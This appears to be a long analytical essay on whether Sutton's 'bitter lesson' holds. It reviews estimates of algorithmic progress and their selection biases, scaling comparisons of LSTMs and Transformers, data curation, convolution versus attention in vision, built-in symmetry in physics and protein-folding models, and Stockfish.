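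A more basic problem is that developers' choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimates in either direction. If the developers with the most resources also have the best methods, a regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers take the lead with smaller training runs, the regression overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

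Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments with a fixed method give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole gap, the true rate is about nine times slower, and required compute halves every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Part of the gap probably arises because Ho and colleagues usually left irreducible loss out of their fits, which alone lowers the exponent. They report that including it made little difference to the halving time. The nine-fold correction is therefore doubtful, but the objection about selection bias applies to every estimate in the table.

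### At the frontier and below it

The share due to compute also depends on which models researchers compare. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer.

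Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30% after a correction for guessing, and the best in the last part, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by 7.5×. They estimate that the extra compute would have raised the score by more than the actual 55 points, but that GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively inefficiently.

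Neither growth figure is exact. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000 relies on an outside estimate. Compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded models with such estimates. The 7.5× depends on which models are included. Their regression on the 122 models from major developers implies only about 2.2×, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

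Efficiency gains help developers match old results much more than they help them set new records. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and the drop is about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Some of this drop may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho points out that the usual count omits the compute that went into the larger model.

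These results may not describe the present frontier. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Rosetta Stone* reports that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and the paper's publication in 2025 was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues added ten such models to their data, the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress fell, though compute was still the largest factor.

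### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers set the compute themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by reverting innovations one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the innovations gave a gain of less than 2×. For example, the gain was 1.44× for a newer way of encoding word order and 1.17× for a newer activation function (the step that makes each layer's output nonlinear).

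The gains also overlapped. If they were independent, their product would make the modern Transformer 21.7× as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9×. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network, brings the total to about 76×, which is still roughly 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The scaling exponent for removable loss was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's lead in compute efficiency by about 2.4. A Transformer with four later improvements reverted had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements mostly shifted the scaling line without changing its slope much. The table shows these results extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>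 FLOP, a typical 2023 budget for a notable model.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the gain, and both yield larger gains at larger scales. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from data, tokenization, smaller innovations or errors in their exponents.

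The LSTM has the stronger inductive bias, so this is the most direct evidence so far for Sutton's second claim, that general methods gain more from added compute. The fitted lines cross at around 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, below the range of the fit, so the LSTM might be better on a small enough compute budget.

However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, so the 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude larger than that of the LSTM runs. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, gives a total gain between 485× and 35,860×. Applying the same change another way gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. In each case the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so that conclusion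 is more secure than the 3,360× estimate.

Differences in tuning may also bias the comparison against LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. On the other hand, the comparison could understate the Transformer's advantage, because their models saw only 128 tokens at a time, and Kaplan and colleagues found that this advantage comes from tokens later in the window.

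A different measurement suggests that smaller innovations contribute more than the table implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this reduction came from the move away from LSTMs. This measurement isn't exactly comparable with the table, because it extends three years further and tracks training time, which can also fall when software makes better use of the chips.

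### Why the credit cannot be cleanly divided

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with steadily more compute. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year, entirely because of the added compute. Compared with an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, the gain stays at 2×.

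In studies that add a time trend to a scaling law, one old innovation whose value rises with compute can look like a steady series of new ideas, because training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. That part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

The split between compute and algorithms has the same problem. For a laboratory that moves from an LSTM trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to a modern Transformer trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines give the following shares of the fall in removable loss, measured on a logarithmic scale.

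| Order of the changes | Credit to the Transformer | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Change the architecture, then add compute | 12% | 88% |
| Add compute, then change the architecture | 37% | 63% |

Both rows start and end at the same point. The new architecture alone delivers 12% of the improvement and the extra compute alone delivers 63%, but the remaining 25% requires both. Shapley values would split that 25% equally, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't measure what caused it. Compute gets the larger share whichever change is counted first, as Sutton's first claim requires. Sutton could also credit the remaining 25% to compute, on the grounds that the Transformer made more compute useful, but the same compute would not have produced that gain without the new architecture.

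## Where data curation, engineering and built-in structure mattered

Most estimates of algorithmic progress combine better data, better engineering and better model designs in one number. The differences between them matter to Sutton's argument, because a method can improve with cleaner text or faster software without containing any more human knowledge of its subject.

### Better text and better models

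In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (an architecture with its training settings) and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to the far larger UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

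The researchers compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss would favour whichever model had trained on text most like the test text. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, while six years of better models gave 3.7×. The researchers call the two effects mostly independent because their sum accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44×, while the measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

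Data curation may matter less for large models. A small model has so little capacity that learning from poor text leaves less room for useful text, while a large one can absorb a bigger, messier collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers must repeat it, and each repetition helps less. Many improvements to models work only in large networks or on long documents, so they had little chance to help in this experiment, whose largest budget was about 58,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

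How well a dataset scores also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a collection from 22 hand-picked sources that include scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English, so it tests little of what a model learns from patents.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests Canon layers with almost 5,000 times as much compute. These layers add to each token's internal representation a learned mixture of that token and the three before it. In a Transformer with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, they raised the average score on 13 benchmarks from 66.9 to 67.7. The choice of text seems to matter more. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia runs of the same size, in which models trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection scored 3 points higher than models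 trained on one rival collection and 7 points higher than models trained on another.

This comparison is rough, because the two averages cover different benchmarks and Allen-Zhu used only one dataset. His ordinary Transformer also beat Nvidia's by 2.5 points on the same data and budget, so differences in tuning and setup can outweigh a new kind of layer. Still, the 0.8-point gain is larger than it looks, since the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit was mostly too small to distinguish from random variation, which supports the suspicion that small experiments underestimate improvements to models.

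Whether curation counts as built-in knowledge depends on how developers do it. OpenWebText relied on people's votes, and the Pile on its makers' choice of sources. Newer collections rely more on learning: some developers train a classifier to predict which text will improve a model's performance, and Nemotron-CC combines quality filters with text rewritten by a language model. Developers can do more of this with more compute, as Sutton would expect. But people still choose the measure of performance, and the result for the Pile illustrates how much that choice can affect which text looks good.

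### Engineering that operation counts miss

Studies of algorithmic progress measure little compute-equivalent gain from some of the most important engineering. FlashAttention computes attention, the step in which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens, with the same result but less data moving in and out of a chip's main memory. This saves time but doesn't change the usual 6ND estimate of training compute. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control. A better version may add little to a small network, but a large one may fail to train without it, in which case no amount of extra compute would let the old method match the new one. Parallel training spreads one run over many chips. Each of Allen-Zhu's largest runs took about 40,000 GPU-hours, which is just over three days on 512 chips but more than four years on one. These techniques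 fit Sutton's account because none of them contains knowledge of language and all of them make more compute usable.

### Convolution and attention in vision

Convolution's small filters build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. The Vision Transformer drops most of this assumption. It cuts an image into square patches and processes them like a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) compared the Vision Transformer with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, on training sets of different sizes.

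ResNets did better than Vision Transformers when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but Vision Transformers did better on a version with 14 million. A second test trained models on random subsets of JFT, a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more.

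With ample data, Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same accuracy. Hybrids that put convolution before the Transformer did slightly better when compute was limited, but not in larger models. The trained Transformers had also learned some of the structure that convolution builds in. They represented neighbouring patches similarly, and parts of their early layers attended mainly to nearby patches. These results fit Sutton's third claim, that built-in knowledge helps at first but later stalls.

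That conclusion depended on which convolutional networks the researchers chose. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a newer family, NFNets, on a version of JFT with about 4 billion images. They compared its ImageNet accuracy with published results for Vision Transformers and estimated the computing time each model needed on the same type of Google chip.

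| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Training cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

An extra technique in the final stage of training raised the NFNet to 90.4%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the Transformers trained on a 3-billion-image version of JFT and NFNets run especially well on this type of chip. But NFNet's loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of stalling. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reported a convolutional network competitive with leading Vision Transformers. It combined design choices that researchers had mostly examined separately over the previous decade.

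Smith and colleagues say their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result supports Sutton's first claim, that compute drives long-run gains. But it counts against his third, because the convolutional network, which has more built-in knowledge, kept pace at the largest scale tested. However, convolution is such a weak assumption that a large model may have little to gain by abandoning it.

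### Symmetry in physical problems

A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. For a rotation g, this means f(g·x) = g·f(x), so rotating a molecule also rotates the predicted forces on its atoms. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Physical laws are the same in every direction, so rotational equivariance holds exactly for many scientific problems, unlike convolution's assumption about nearby pixels.

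Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide. They compared a standard Transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, with symmetry built in, at compute budgets from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The equivariant model had about half the loss at every budget. Its scaling exponent was 0.236 and the standard model's was 0.268, with overlapping confidence intervals, so building in symmetry lowered the loss without measurably changing how fast it fell as compute increased.

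On the fitted curves, the standard Transformer needs about 21 times as much compute to match the equivariant one at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, and about 9 times as much at 10<sup>19</sup>. The intervals overlap, so this decline is uncertain. The gain may also be much smaller in practice, because training times differed by up to a factor of ten between models with equal nominal FLOP, and the equivariant code used the chips inefficiently. If the equivariant model took ten times as long to train per FLOP, it would lose its advantage at the largest budget.

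The equivariant model's lead grew when Brehmer and colleagues limited the training data. They could close that gap with data augmentation, applying random rotations and other symmetry transformations to the standard model's training examples, but this took thousands of passes over the data. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reached a different conclusion about the slope in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four networks on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, which normally requires compute-intensive quantum-mechanical calculations. The networks pass information between neighbouring atoms. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

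| Network | Built-in geometry | Compute exponent | Effect of 10× compute on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | −28% |
| MC-EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | −33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | −44% |
| eSEN | More detailed quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | −60% |

The ratio of the plain network's loss to eSEN's grows by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. The slopes ranked the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of FLOP, so inefficient code does not explain the ranking. On the fitted lines, eSEN is worse than GemNet-OC below about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and better above it, so small experiments can mislead about knowledge-based methods too.

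Training the plain network to respect symmetry did not make its curve steeper. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for predictions that failed to rotate correctly, which required six times as much computation per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. In a separate test with 1% of the data and 100 passes over it, randomly rotating the examples prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still widened as compute grew.

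These results are the clearest evidence so far against Sutton's second claim, that general methods gain more from added compute, because domain knowledge produced an advantage that grew with scale. The larger gains came with richer descriptions of geometry. Within eSEN, using more detailed geometric quantities also steepened the scaling curve. Rotational symmetry alone does not account for most of the advantage, since the simplest equivariant network's exponent was only slightly higher than the plain network's.

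The four networks differ in other ways, so the table isolates one assumption less cleanly than the comparison by Brehmer and colleagues. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary Transformers unstable on this task, so the general baseline was not a Transformer. Each model had to fit on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. A better general method might scale differently, and the lines could bend at larger budgets.

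### Protein folding without built-in symmetry

Protein structures obey the same rotational symmetry, yet AlphaFold's developers built it into one version and removed it from the next. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which contained a lot of domain knowledge. Its input included the sequences of related proteins, aligned so the network could detect which parts had evolved together. Its "triangle updates" reflected the requirement that the distances between any three points be consistent, and its last stage was equivariant.

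The knowledge of protein structure built into AlphaFold 2 made up for a shortage of data, since experimenters had determined the structures of only about 100,000 unique proteins. In the CASP14 prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that equivariance was unnecessary and left it out, applying random rotations during training instead. AlphaFold 3 predicted individual proteins and complexes more accurately than an earlier AlphaFold version for complexes. Many other parts also changed, so this comparison does not show what equivariance would have added at equal compute.

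AlphaFold 3 also retained domain knowledge. It kept the part that tracks relations between pairs of amino acids largely unchanged, and it included a smaller component for processing related sequences. Its accuracy still fell for proteins with few known relatives.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed much more. It uses no aligned sequences, triangle updates or special representation of pairs, and relies on standard Transformer blocks and random rotations. ESMFold, in the table below, keeps a pair representation but replaces aligned sequences with a language model trained on proteins. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match.

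| Model | Mean TM-score, CAMEO22 | Mean TM-score, CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier benchmark but is far behind on CASP14. Its largest model scores 0.109 higher on CASP14 than one a thirtieth of its size, but it also had about four times as much training data and still trails AlphaFold 2 by 0.125. SimpleFold scores higher than ESMFold on one benchmark and lower on the other, which suggests that much of AlphaFold 2's lead on CASP14 comes from its use of related sequences, and less from its special treatment of geometry.

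SimpleFold also benefits indirectly from the specialised knowledge its architecture leaves out. Its largest version was trained on nearly 9 million structures, almost all of them predicted by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2. Those predictions were accurate because of knowledge the systems' designers had built in. SimpleFold therefore shows that a general architecture can learn to do much of what a specialised one does, but not that it could have learned this from experimental data alone.

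### Stockfish

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its rival Leela had started with only the rules and become the best in the world by playing against itself on an enormous scale. Stockfish searched quickly but evaluated each position using hand-written rules. Its developers replaced those rules with a learned network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, and Stockfish took the lead. Breunig argues that they succeeded by using a smaller model in a specialised program, not by adding compute.

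Stockfish uses search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, and its decisive change replaced hand-written chess knowledge with a learned network. A small network evaluates positions faster than a large one, so the same processor can examine more of them. Stockfish's developers found a better way to divide compute between evaluating positions and searching, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did between parameters and data.

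The parts still built by hand are mainly the rules for which moves to search deeply and which to skip. Chess programs commonly test what would happen if the player to move passed instead. If the position would still be very strong for that player, they stop searching that line. This rule works because moving is nearly always better than passing, but it fails in some endgames. Breunig's case shows that a program can lead its field while keeping such rules. It doesn't show whether they lose value on faster machines, because it gives no curve of either program's strength against compute.

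### When structure pays

Built-in structure helped most when data were scarce or when the assumption behind it was exactly true. Convolution helped most with a few million images or fewer, and AlphaFold 2's designers had few known protein structures to work with. In these cases, the assumptions supplied information that the data did not. A model also never has to unlearn an exact assumption, whereas an approximate one, such as the idea that nearby pixels belong together, can eventually limit its performance.

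Neither condition reliably predicts what happens at scale. Rotational symmetry is exact in all three scientific problems, yet its benefit was roughly constant for colliding objects, grew with compute for molecular forces when combined with richer geometry, and seemed dispensable in AlphaFold 3. Canon layers rest on a looser assumption, that neighbouring tokens are useful to each other, and whether their benefit lasted at scale depended on the architecture. In Allen-Zhu's Transformers, they saved 25% of training tokens at 1.3 billion parameters and 28% at 8 billion. In gated linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, the saving fell from 62% to 24% over the same range.
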